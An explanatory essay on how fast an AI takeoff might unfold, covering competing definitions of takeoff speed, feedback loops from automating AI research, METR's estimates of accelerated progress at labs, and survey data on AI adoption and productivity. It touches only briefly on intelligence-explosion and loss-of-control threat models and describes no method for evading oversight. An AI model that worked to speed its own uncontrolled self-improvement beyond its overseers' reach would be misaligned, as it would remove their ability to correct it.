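# How the speed of AI takeoff affects the pace of change in education and work

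## What is an AI takeoff, and how is its speed measured?

An AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from doing a minor share of human work to being able to do nearly all of it. The idea comes from writers who worried about the safety of very powerful machines, but the length of the period also matters for work and education. During a thirty-year takeoff, most people can finish something like the career they trained for, and schools can change their courses gradually. A student could enrol in a degree before a two-year takeoff starts and graduate after it is over. People usually call a takeoff slow when it lasts many years and fast when it lasts months or a very few years, though writers differ widely on where to draw the line.

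### Takeoff speed and timelines

Takeoff speed is distinct from timelines, which forecast when AI will reach a given level. A textbook from CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, describes takeoff speed as how quickly the abilities and effects of transformative AI grow once it arrives, whether over years or over days and weeks.

A forecast of "human-level AI by 2050" is compatible with both a slow and a fast takeoff. Suppose AI can do a fifth of all office work in 2028 but can't do the rest until 2050. In this case, AI arrives early and takeoff is slow. Someone who is 25 in 2028 would spend more than twenty years adapting, dropping some tasks, picking up others and perhaps retraining twice. Now suppose AI can't do that first fifth until 2049 but can do the rest by 2050, so that AI arrives late and takeoff is fast. The same person would have two fairly undisturbed decades and then, at 46, about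 twelve months in which most of their work changes.

In 2023, the AI company OpenAI treated how soon AGI arrives and how fast takeoff goes as separate questions. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across the board.) Its *Planning for AGI and beyond* described a two-by-two grid of short or long timelines and slow or fast takeoffs. Many at the company thought short timelines and a slow takeoff were the safest combination, partly because an early start leaves less of a "compute overhang", a stock of spare computing power that a new system could suddenly use. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*, an essay by two people outside OpenAI, defends the same view. Timelines and takeoff speed may still be correlated, but people disagree even about the direction of the correlation.

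### Three measures of speed

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known classification of takeoff speeds in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He measures the time from when a machine reaches human-level general intelligence to when it is radically more intelligent than people. According to *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to the book, a slow takeoff takes decades or centuries, a moderate one takes months or years, and a fast one takes minutes to days. Bostrom thought a fast or moderate takeoff was likely but did not rule out a slow one.

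Bostrom measures takeoff from the point when a machine reaches human-level general intelligence, which is very late for anyone interested in jobs. Such a machine could already do most office work, so knowing that takeoff will be "slow" in his sense wouldn't help a bookkeeper predict how long the job will last.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed in 2018 to measure takeoff speed by economic growth instead. By this measure, a takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. If the one-year doubling comes first, the takeoff is fast. In a slow takeoff, an eight-year doubling should likewise come before a two-year doubling.

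An economy that doubles in *T* years grows by 2^(1/*T*) − 1 a year, which is about 19% for a four-year doubling and 100% for a one-year doubling. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) put world growth in 2025 at 3.4%, according to Xinhua's *IMF lowers global growth forecast for 2026 to 3.1 pct* (2026), and at that rate a doubling takes about 21 years. By July 2026 the fund expected 3.0% for 2026 and 3.4% for 2027, according to Australian Industry Group's *Global forecasts July 2026* (2026). Christiano's *slow* takeoff, in which the world economy doubles over four years, therefore needs growth more than five times as fast as today's.

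History offers little precedent for anything quicker. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) searched estimates of world output for any doubling that was not preceded by one taking at most four times as long. It found two apparent cases, one between 4,000 and 3,000 BC and a less certain one between 10,000 and 4,000 BC, around the beginning of agriculture. The Industrial Revolution does not qualify. Estimates for the Stone Age economy are very sparse, so the two exceptions are weak evidence.

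Whether a takeoff is slow or fast by Christiano's definition depends on how quickly AI output grows. In the simplest case, AI is a perfect substitute for workers, total output is human output plus AI output, and human output grows by 3% a year. If AI output triples every year, the first one-year doubling of total output begins when AI output roughly equals human output. Total output has already slightly more than doubled over the previous four years, so the takeoff is slow. If AI output grows tenfold every year, the one-year doubling begins when AI produces only about an eighth as much as humans. Total output has then risen by only about a quarter over the previous four years, so the takeoff is fast. In practice, humans and AI often produce more together than they would separately, which brings gains forward and makes a slow takeoff more likely.

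Tom Davidson, then a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy, proposed a third measure in 2023. It is the time from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value, to AI that could automate 100% of them. This period ends roughly where Bostrom's begins, and it is the one that matters most to workers. As Scott Alexander explained on the blog Astral Codex Ten, "could" means that the AI is capable enough in principle. Companies still have to adapt it to particular tasks, and it needs a robot body to do physical work such as plumbing.

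Davidson published probabilities for takeoffs of different lengths, on the condition that AI able to do all cognitive tasks arrives by 2100:

| Davidson's 2023 estimates | Under 3 months | Under 1 year | Under 3 years | Under 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive tasks in the whole economy | 10% | 25% | 50% | 80% |
| Tasks in AI research and development only | – | 10% | 30% | 70% |
| Whole economy, if full automation needs far less computing power than Davidson assumed | – | 40% | 70% | 90% |

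The whole-economy takeoff is shorter than the one for AI research because Davidson expected AI to automate much of AI research first. By the time AI could do a fifth of the work in the rest of the economy, it would already be speeding up its own development. These numbers are now out of date. Davidson described them at the time as in flux and not robust, and the model behind them put full automation around 2043. It also assumed that investors would recognize AI's importance in about 2034, a date that Alexander already found far too conservative in 2023.

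Davidson's model implies that if full automation takes less computing power, it arrives sooner and the takeoff is shorter. OpenAI's overhang argument implies the opposite, that an earlier AGI means a slower takeoff. Christiano's test tends to agree with Davidson's model, because when very powerful AI is only a few years off, weaker systems have little time to spread and double the economy first. Neither point refutes the overhang argument, which concerns a jump in computing power after the first AGI. But Davidson's result is more relevant to workers, who care about how many years of partial automation come before full automation.

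Because three measures of takeoff speed are in use, "slow" and "fast" mean little unless the measure is named. If AI went from doing 20% of cognitive tasks to 100% in three years and reached superintelligence a year later, the takeoff would be moderate on Bostrom's scale. On Christiano's, it would be fast unless the economy somehow doubled over four years first. Alexander had called scenarios like Davidson's slow but later withdrew the label, comparing them to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but very steep.

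### Is economic output a good gauge?

Critics of Christiano's measure argue that AI could become extremely capable well before anything unusual shows up in gross domestic product (GDP), the standard measure of output. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) make a version of this point in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND that language models largely drafted and the researchers checked. They observe that measures of capability and output diverge if rapid gains happen inside laboratories before anyone deploys the result. High running costs can have the same effect, because a human-level system that costs $10,000 an hour to run would replace hardly anyone.

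Output statistics can also fail to distinguish between AI systems with very different capabilities. Suppose AI makes half of the goods in the economy much cheaper to produce and barely affects the other half. Measured output then depends very little on whether the first half became ten or ten thousand times cheaper, because the cost of the other half dominates the total.

Some critics of using world economic growth to measure takeoff also cite European expansion, when the balance of power shifted long before growth rose. By 1700 European states ruled most of the Americas and controlled ports along the coasts of Africa and Asia, but growth in world output did not pick up much until about 1850. The example is weakened by earlier signs of change in the leading countries. Britain's population grew by about 0.39% a year between 1500 and 1700, nearly three times its rate over the previous five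 centuries, so an observer tracking those countries instead of the world average could have anticipated a major change.

Christiano's side replies first that less powerful AI comes before very powerful AI and is already worth a great deal of money, so the economy should show the change early. This prediction could be wrong. The second reply, which is simpler and more persuasive for education and work, is that economic output is close to what most people would notice. An unreleased model doesn't change wages or school courses unless people hear about it and act on what they expect. The critics are mostly asking when humanity might lose control of AI, and GDP may well be a late and noisy signal of that. The delay is less of a problem for measuring when ordinary life changes, because those changes also come late.

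### Capability, diffusion and adjustment

Distinguishing three speeds resolves much of this dispute. The speed of capability is how fast the best AI systems improve. The speed of diffusion is how fast a technology goes from being available to being in ordinary use. The speed of adjustment is how fast people and institutions can respond, by retraining, changing what schools teach or rewriting laws.

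Sarma and colleagues draw a similar distinction between when a capability first exists, when it is deployed in widely used products, and when it begins to have measurable effects on society. They point out that a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045 may both be right. The gap between stages has varied enormously. American factories took two to four decades after first adopting electricity to show productivity gains across whole sectors, whereas ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its launch. The two figures measure somewhat different things, since signing up for a chatbot is a much smaller change than rebuilding a factory.

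OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* considers the speed of takeoff relative to society's ability to adjust. The company preferred a gradual transition to a sudden one because it would give people and governments time to see what was happening, adapt the economy and write rules. OpenAI also sells the systems it proposed to release gradually, so the argument suits its business. The research organisation Forethought is more worried. Its *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns that very rapid AI progress would force decisions far faster than human institutions can handle, with no room for slow trial and error.

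If AI is adopted slowly, a fast takeoff could feel like a slow one. In 2023, Davidson guessed that AI would go from being able to do 20% of cognitive tasks to being able to do all of them in about three years. With little confidence, Davidson also guessed that AI would take about ten years to go from actually doing 20% of economic tasks to doing more than 95%, provided that it stayed under human control. Capability would then grow by about 27 percentage points a year and use by about 7.5. An accountant in that world would live through a decade of steady upheaval and might never notice that AI had been able to do all cognitive tasks for most of it.

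That slowness could end abruptly, however. In a truly slow takeoff, employers have to wait for the technology to be developed. Here it already exists, so its use could catch up very quickly once the obstacle is removed, whether that is a regulation or a laboratory's decision to keep its best systems to itself. The reverse combination is also possible. Sarma and colleagues note that modest improvements in capability could transform the economy if businesses adopted them fast enough.

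### Some economic terms

Research on AI and work often uses four terms from labour economics. Exposure is the share of an occupation's tasks that AI can do, or that researchers observe it doing. The first version measures capability and the second measures diffusion, so a job can score high on one and low on the other. Automation means that AI does a task instead of a worker. Augmentation means that AI helps a worker do it, as when a lawyer uses AI to find relevant cases and then writes the argument. The labour share is the part of national income that goes to workers rather than to the owners of capital, such as buildings, machines and software.

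GDP growth during a takeoff also doesn't measure how much workers gain, because the labour share of income can change. If output doubled while the labour share fell by half, workers as a group would earn the same total as before.

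## How fast is AI advancing, and could the pace jump?

So far, the pace of AI progress has depended mainly on human researchers, who design AI systems and decide how to train them. If AI takes over that work, each improvement in AI would also make it better at research, and progress could become much faster within a few years. People in other jobs would then have less time between when AI first becomes useful in their work and when it can do nearly all of it.

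### A feedback loop in AI research

Software can directly do much of the work of AI research, such as writing code, running experiments on large computers and interpreting the results. Tom Davidson, who proposed measuring takeoff from 20% to 100% of cognitive tasks, describes a three-step feedback loop in *Updates from METR report* (2026). A more capable AI does more and better research. This raises total research effort, which also depends on the computing power available for experiments. The extra effort produces a still more capable AI, which starts the next round.

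A loop like this speeds up progress, but progress keeps accelerating only if the gains from each round outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025) expresses this condition using a number, *r*, the number of times output doubles when the total input so far doubles.

Suppose a system has 200 units of accumulated input and produces 20 units of output a year, a tenth of which becomes new input. Input then grows by 1% a year. If output has doubled to 40 by the time input doubles to 400, growth stays at 1%. If output has quadrupled to 80, growth rises to 2%, and it rises to 4% if the same thing happens at the next doubling of input. The number of times output doubles when input doubles is *r*, which is 1 in the steady case and 2 in the accelerating one. If *r* is below 1, each doubling takes longer than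 the one before.

It matters a great deal whether *r* is slightly above or slightly below 1. With an *r* of 1.2, each doubling takes about 13% less time than the last, so if the first takes a year, the formula gives an unlimited number of doublings in less than eight years. With an *r* of 0.8, each doubling takes about 15% longer than the last, so growth gradually slows. Economists call the date at which such a formula reaches infinity a singularity. Nothing real becomes infinite, and Forethought expects *r* to fall below 1 eventually as technology nears physical limits.

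Forethought considered three loops and guessed how likely each was to produce accelerating progress by itself:

| Loop | What AI improves | Estimated *r* | Chance of acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Training methods and other programs | About 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6 | 50% |
| Chip technology | The design of chips and of the process for making them | Comfortably above 1 | 65% |
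| Chip production | The robots and factories that make chips | Above 1 | 80% |

The values of *r* add up when loops run together. A software loop with an *r* of 0.7 and a chip technology loop with an *r* of 0.5 would each slow down alone, but their combined *r* of 1.2 is enough for progress to accelerate. Forethought therefore put the chance of acceleration at 75% for software and chip technology combined, and at 90% for all three loops. The software loop could cause the most sudden jump, because better software doesn't need new factories, but it is also the least certain. Past efficiency gains imply an *r* of about 1.4 for image recognition and only 0.8 for computer chess. Forethought called the piece a rough research note, and its percentages leave out regulation and any decision to slow down.

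### When does growth become explosive?

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) presents a fuller model of these loops. In this semi-endogenous growth model, ideas get harder to find as technology advances.

In the simplest model of this kind, which has one sector, the level of technology *A* grows at a rate proportional to *R*^λ / *A*^β, where *R* is research effort. λ measures how much extra effort helps, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. While people do the research, *R* grows slowly and the rising *A*^β holds progress back. If AI does the research, *R* grows in line with *A*, and the growth rate becomes proportional to *A*^(λ−β). Growth then accelerates without limit if λ is greater than β, which is equivalent to *r* being above 1.

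Davidson and colleagues extend this to many sectors and add two feedback loops between them. In the technological loop, research and automation in one sector make research in other sectors more productive. In the economic loop, higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive in their model if the two loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns to ideas.

They then ran a simple simulation with numbers chosen to match trends in AI progress. When AI did all software research and automation in other sectors was only 5%, the simulation reached a singularity within six years. The simulation assumes full automation of software research and does not predict when that will happen. The result also depends on past trends being a good guide to the strength of the feedback loops, and it holds despite bottlenecks only if AI takes over tasks fast enough.

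If the simulation behind the 5% figure is roughly right, AI could start a takeoff inside a few companies while most other work has barely changed. People in ordinary workplaces might therefore not see it coming.

### What could slow the loop?

Computing power could limit the pace of AI progress. Researchers test ideas by training models, and a laboratory with a million AI researchers would still have a fixed number of chips. Some useful methods may also work only at larger scales, so nobody could discover them without bigger computers. Some economists have argued that this limit would slow progress almost at once. Davidson thinks recent evidence rules that out, because AI research labour already seems to have roughly doubled the pace at one company, but he still finds it plausible that computing power will become the bottleneck a bit later.

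Tasks that still need people also limit how much AI can speed up research. If AI did 80% of the research work instantly and people did the rest at their usual speed, research would go at most five times faster. In *Research acceleration* (2026), a September account of its staff's use of AI, OpenAI predicted that the tasks hardest to automate would take up a growing share of its researchers' effort. People at OpenAI still set priorities and judge which results to pursue.

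Companies could also slow down on purpose. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reported that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, hoped the industry would slow down and wanted mandatory safety rules. But partial restrictions may slow progress less than they seem to. In August 2026, OpenAI put security restrictions on work with its Astra model, and the computing power that researchers used for experiments on models of that class fell by 59% in a week. About 85% of the freed computing power went to experiments on other models.

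### How fast is AI advancing now?

The research organisation Epoch AI combines the results of many AI tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In September 2026 it estimated that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. In November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174, five points above the previous best, according to *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

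Epoch found that progress had already sped up once on three of four measures, including the index, at about the time companies introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Progress on the fourth measure, a set of unusual programming problems, did not speed up. Epoch suggests this may be because those problems allow only five attempts and no outside tools, a setting that recent training has not focused on.

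A different measure, pretraining loss, suggests a much sharper change. Companies first train a language model to predict text, and loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. In November 2026, OpenAI published the loss of 13 of its models on a sample of its own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated that the logarithm of this loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

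That doesn't mean AI is improving seven times as fast. Pretraining loss leaves out the next stage of training, reinforcement learning, which teaches a model to solve problems and write code by rewarding good results (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). This omission can matter a lot. For example, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss, but their capability scores were 127 and 149 (Lorica, 2026, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*).

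The slow early period also makes the later one look more dramatic. OpenAI's pretraining improved little in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, according to *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026). In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that the company failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of ordinary human research all at once. This explanation fits the timing of the drop without requiring AI to have sped anything up. A catch-up would end once OpenAI had used up its backlog of ideas and spare computing power, whereas a feedback loop would continue, so the next year of data should help show which is happening.

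### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

The most detailed outside evidence comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic in 2026, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main results. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks around twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times. On Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, improvement was 1.9 times as fast, or 1.4 times when METR included models from all developers.

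Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR guessed AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, was confident that faster growth in computing power for training did not explain the change, and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Readers can't fully check this reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

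A comparison of companies suggests a less dramatic reading of the same trend. The blogger nostalgebraist made it in response to METR's report, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running page of notes begun that year. OpenAI's progress on the Epoch index roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models and AI agents were still too weak to help much with research. Anthropic's progress did the same in late 2025, perhaps because Anthropic got the same benefit from reasoning training a year later. If so, the industry has not doubled its speed twice, and much of what METR attributes to AI labour has another cause.

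OpenAI's figures show AI doing a lot of its research work, though people often step in. By mid-August 2026, its research organisation was running 3.1 eight-hour days of AI agent time for every day of human labour. The company said it had built an "automated research intern" that could carry out well-defined tasks that take a skilled researcher a few days. But among successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, people had stepped in at least once in over half.

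OpenAI's November follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), found that agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help, twice the share in March. According to Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, the agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of tasks that involved writing code to run finished models. Those failures matter more than the average suggests, because a laboratory can't fully automate its research while people still have to do one essential part of it.

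Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in October 2026, even though AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). A month later Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains, as The News International reported. Both statements could be true if AI's help offset the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. The situation may also have changed within weeks, or Kavukcuoglu may have credited AI with more than the company's measurements supported while promoting new models.

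These reports make it likely that AI is speeding up research at some laboratories, but how much is still very uncertain. They are much weaker evidence that *r* is above 1. A company that doubles its speed by adopting good tools has made a one-off gain. For an explosion, the speedup would have to keep growing, from two times to three to five, without a matching increase in chips. Davidson therefore became much more confident that AI research will soon be fully automated, but only moderately more confident that an explosion would follow.

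AI researchers were already divided on this before the 2026 results. In interviews with 25 leading researchers from AI companies and universities in August and September 2025, 20 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than the researchers at leading companies. Company researchers see unreleased systems that academics don't, but they work among people who have bet their careers on rapid progress, so neither group's view is clearly more reliable.

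### How much warning would workers get?

Equally fast improvements in AI can feel very different at work, depending on which tasks improve. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee et al., 2026) contrasts two patterns. In a crashing wave, AI quickly goes from nearly always failing at some group of tasks to nearly always succeeding. In a rising tide, it gets somewhat better at almost everything each year.

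To find out which pattern is closer to the truth, the researchers took more than 6,000 tasks from the US Department of Labor's list of what each occupation involves. They included only tasks where text-based AI could plausibly save at least 10% of the time, which excluded purely physical work. They wrote realistic examples of the tasks and gave them to 41 AI models. People with experience of the job then made over 60,000 judgements, scoring each answer from 1 to 9 on how a manager would see it. A score of 7 or more meant the manager could use the answer without edits.

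Across all the models, 60% of answers met that standard. About 50% were at least as good as an average worker's, and 27% were better. Success ranged from 50% for legal tasks to 69% for the text-based parts of installation, maintenance and repair.

AI's success rate was only about 6.6 percentage points lower on tasks that took people ten times as long, so there was no sharp boundary between what AI could and couldn't do. Earlier studies, mostly of software tasks, had found a much steeper drop. Newer models also improved by about the same amount on short and long tasks, which is consistent with a rising tide.

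The leading models' success rate on tasks of about an hour and a half rose from roughly 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to over 70% in the third quarter of 2025. The same progress looks much faster when measured by the length of task that AI could do at a given success rate, which doubled every 2.7 months. Task length has so little effect on success that a gain of 8 to 10 percentage points a year is enough to produce several doublings in length.

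Broad gains give more warning because weaker versions of the change arrive first. An insurance clerk might find that AI drafts six letters in ten well enough to send, then seven, then eight. The clerk and a college that trains clerks can both see the trend, and the clerk has time to learn other work. In a crashing wave, AI would keep failing at a task until shortly before it succeeded, which would give workers false reassurance. But a rising tide leaves fewer safe jobs to move to, because AI is getting better at other text-based work as well. Gradual gains can also lead to sudden decisions, since an employer who needs 95% reliability may change nothing at 80% or 90% and then reorganise a whole department once AI reaches 95%.

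If the trend continues, Mertens and colleagues expect AI to complete 88% to 97% of these tasks to a minimally sufficient standard by 2030. They regard this as an upper bound, since computing power or new ideas could run short, but that now looks doubtful. Their data end in the third quarter of 2025, just before the period in which METR found that Anthropic's progress had doubled in speed. At the study's pace, a failure rate of 30% would fall to 10% in about four years, in late 2029, but at twice that pace it would reach 10% in late 2027. Nobody has yet shown that the recent gains carry over fully to ordinary office tasks, and test results can differ greatly from practical usefulness. METR's *Notes* include a finding from March 2026 that software maintainers would reject about half of the AI-written code that passed a standard automated test.

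Workers also get warning only from the AI systems they can see. In the 2025 interviews, 17 of the 25 researchers expected companies or governments to increasingly keep AI with advanced coding or research abilities for their own use. AI could then improve for some time inside a laboratory before the public had access to it, and a single release would bring several years of progress into the workplace at once.

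## How quickly does a new AI capability change ordinary work?

When a company releases a more capable AI model, employers can start using it the same day, but their work usually changes much later. An employer has to find out whether the AI is reliable enough and whether it costs less than the people now doing the task. It then has to redesign the work, train staff, decide who is responsible for mistakes and persuade customers to accept the result. Faster AI progress directly shortens only the reliability and cost steps, so many workplaces could still change slowly even if AI capability takes off fast.

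### From a capable model to a changed workplace

AI is less reliable on a whole job than on a single task, because errors accumulate. If AI gets each step right 95% of the time and the errors are independent, it completes a twenty-step job without a mistake only 36% of the time. At 99% per step, that rises to 82%. *Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026) cites expert tests in which AI models scored 67% on self-contained professional tasks but 24% on work with many steps. Both scores come from models older than today's best.

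Good test results also may not carry over to the workplace. *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 Knight First Amendment Institute essay by computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, gives the example of a hospital tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool looked accurate when its developer, Epic, tested it, but missed about two-thirds of cases in real hospitals.

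How much time AI saves depends on how long its output takes to check. Suppose an employee takes an hour to write a report, and AI produces a usable draft seven times in ten. If the employee can judge a draft in ten minutes and rewrites the bad ones from scratch, the average time falls to 28 minutes. If judging takes 45 minutes, because the employee has to trace every figure to its source, the average is 63 minutes, which is longer than writing the report without AI. This may help explain why programmers took up AI so readily, since automatic tests do much of their checking.

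Training workers also takes time, and much of it is trial and error. The St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) draws on surveys of nearly 14,000 workers between August 2025 and May 2026. Those who had used generative AI for at least six months used it for more of their tasks than newer users did. Age, education and sex explained little of the difference in use between people doing similar work.

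The same surveys suggest that law and liability matter a lot. Only 16.8% of medical secretaries and administrative assistants used AI, although a common measure of exposure to AI predicted 61%. These workers handle sensitive records, and their mistakes can have serious consequences. By contrast, 49% of laundry and dry-cleaning workers used AI, about twice the predicted share. Workers who can decide how to do their jobs often find unplanned uses for it.

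Customers and the public can also hold back a technology that works. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, cite resistance to self-driving cars despite their better safety record, and bans on legal advice from AI. A better model doesn't remove these obstacles by itself, though years of good results might.

### Electric motors and the productivity J-curve

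Redesigning the work is often the slowest step, and the electrification of American factories is the standard example. Thomas Edison opened a central power station in New York in 1882, but electric motors still supplied less than 5% of factories' mechanical power around 1900, according to the economic historian Paul David's *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). They supplied about half by the early 1920s, when manufacturing productivity finally surged.

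In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned a long overhead shaft. Belts ran from the shaft to every machine, so owners placed machines within reach of the shaft, often on several floors. Many owners first replaced the steam engine with one large electric motor and kept the shafts and belts. This saved some fuel but left the work much as it was.

The large gains came when engineers gave each machine its own small electric motor. Owners could then arrange machines in the order in which the product moved, build lighter single-storey factories, and stop one machine for repairs without stopping the rest. But existing factories had to abandon usable buildings to make the change, and engineers and managers had to learn to run the new kind of plant. New factories in growing industries could adopt the better layout sooner because they had no old buildings to replace.

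When companies reorganize work around a new technology, measured productivity can dip before it rises. In 2021, the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson named this pattern the "productivity J-curve". Suppose a company with 100 employees makes 100 units a week. It moves ten of them to redesigning its work around AI, and output falls to 90, a 10% drop in measured productivity. Two years later, the same 100 employees make 130 units a week, 44% more than at the low point.

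The ten employees were producing a better way of working, but national statistics mostly don't count that as output. The statistics therefore understate productivity during the redesign. Later they overstate productivity growth, because they leave out the earlier investment that made it possible.

The J-curve makes weak early figures hard to interpret. A dip might mean that companies are investing in a large future gain, or that they are wasting money. To tell which, an economist would need evidence such as how many employees have been moved to redesigning work, and whether the companies that did this earliest have begun to outperform the others.

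### How much work uses AI now?

The US Census Bureau asks a large sample of businesses every two weeks whether they have recently used AI. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports that the share answering yes rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to about 10% by late 2025. Until November 2025, the question covered only AI used in producing goods or services. The bureau then widened it to any business function, and this change in wording raised the figure to about 18%.

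On the Census Bureau's wider question, the share of businesses using AI rose from 17.3% in mid-November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026, according to bureau results compiled in Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. The latest figure is 25.0%, for the two weeks to 1 November. By then the bureau had changed the wording again, replacing "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" because of an executive order (Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*). If the share grows by about eight percentage points a year, it will reach half in late 2029.

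So far, businesses have anticipated this growth. In late 2025, just over 20% expected to be using AI within six months, and just over 21% were using it in the second quarter of 2026, according to TechInformed, a trade publication reporting on a government working paper. This is consistent with gradual diffusion, at least among existing firms.

Other sources give much higher figures for firms. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of businesses paid for an AI product or service in September 2026. But its data come from the payments company Ramp, whose customers may not be typical. For *Firm Data on AI* (2026), Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia and found that 69% of firms used AI. The executives themselves used it for an average of only 1.5 hours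 a week.

Even the Census Bureau's lower figure greatly overstates how much work people do with AI. Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker*, which covers generative AI such as chatbots, shows the difference when its results are set beside the bureau's:

| Measure for the United States | Share | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Businesses that used AI in the last two weeks | 25.0% | To 1 November 2026 |
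| Workers who used generative AI for their job | 40.5% | August 2026 |
| Work hours spent using generative AI | 5.3% | August 2026 |
| Work hours saved by using it | 2.1% | August 2026 |

A company with 200 employees counts as an AI user if one person in marketing spent ten minutes last week drafting an advertisement with a chatbot, even if nobody else used AI. Using responses to the bureau's more detailed questions, Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026) found in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* that 57% of businesses using AI did so in three or fewer functions. About 10% of businesses answered those questions, so this figure could be off if AI users were more likely to reply.

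The share of workers who use AI can exceed the share of firms that use it, even while the share of work done with AI stays small. Large firms are more likely to use AI, so the 18% of firms that used it in the winter of 2025–26 employed 32% of workers. Some people also use AI at firms that haven't formally adopted it.

Worker surveys give fairly similar estimates of AI use when they cover the same period. In March 2026, 55% of workers had used AI on the job for at least one of 11 listed tasks, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026). But 30% of those users had not done so in the past week, so about 39% of all workers had. The St. Louis Fed's *Does generative AI save time at work?* puts weekly use at 39.2% for the second quarter.

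A saving of 2.1% of all work hours is about 50 minutes in a 40-hour week, averaged over everyone. If all of the saving came from the hours spent using AI, work that would have taken about seven and a half hours took a little over five. AI therefore seems to help quite a lot where people use it, but they use it for a small part of their work. The August figures were lower than those for the spring, when 45% of workers used generative AI and it assisted with 6.3% of hours. One survey round isn't enough to tell whether use really fell or the difference is noise.

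These surveys ask people how much they use AI, so they could increasingly miss the use that matters most, which is work AI agents do on their own. An agent that answers a company's customers all night may not add to any employee's hours of use. If agents take over whole processes, hours of use could stay flat while the amount of work AI does rises quickly.

### What can productivity and the labour share show?

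National figures don't yet show a clear effect of AI. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November that output per hour in American businesses outside farming was 2.1% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. That figure reflects everything that affects productivity, so it can't show by itself how much AI contributed.

Results from the worker surveys suggest why an effect would be hard to see. The share of work hours that generative AI saved rose from 1.6% in the third quarter of 2024 to 2.1% in August 2026. If employers had turned every saved hour into extra output, productivity growth would have risen by only about a quarter of a percentage point a year, which is hard to distinguish from ordinary fluctuations. Some workers probably took the saved time as a break or used it to improve their work in ways that output statistics don't capture.

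Yotzov and colleagues surveyed executives, and nine in ten reported that AI had had no effect on productivity or employment at their companies over the previous three years. The executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% and cut employment by 0.7% over the next three years. Companies increasingly mention AI when they discuss productivity with investors, according to the St. Louis Fed's *AI and Productivity* (2026), but they have a reason to present their AI spending as a success.

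In the Census Bureau's survey, 95.7% of firms reported that AI had not changed their total employment in the past six months, and the rest split almost evenly between increases and decreases. A firm's total employment can stay the same even if it changes whom it hires, for example by taking on fewer beginners. Bonney and colleagues also found that job cuts were more common at businesses that used AI in more functions and invested more in changing how they operated. After accounting for these factors, they found no significant link between job cuts and wider use of AI by individual workers. As with electrification, the large effects seem to come when businesses redesign how they operate.

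The labour share of US gross domestic income, which is the part that goes to employees' pay and benefits, fell to a record low of 49.6% in the third quarter of 2026, according to a December report in the International Business Times. That put 2026 on course to be the first year below half since records began in 1929. Automation could cause such a fall, because a business that replaces workers with software pays less in wages and keeps more as profit.

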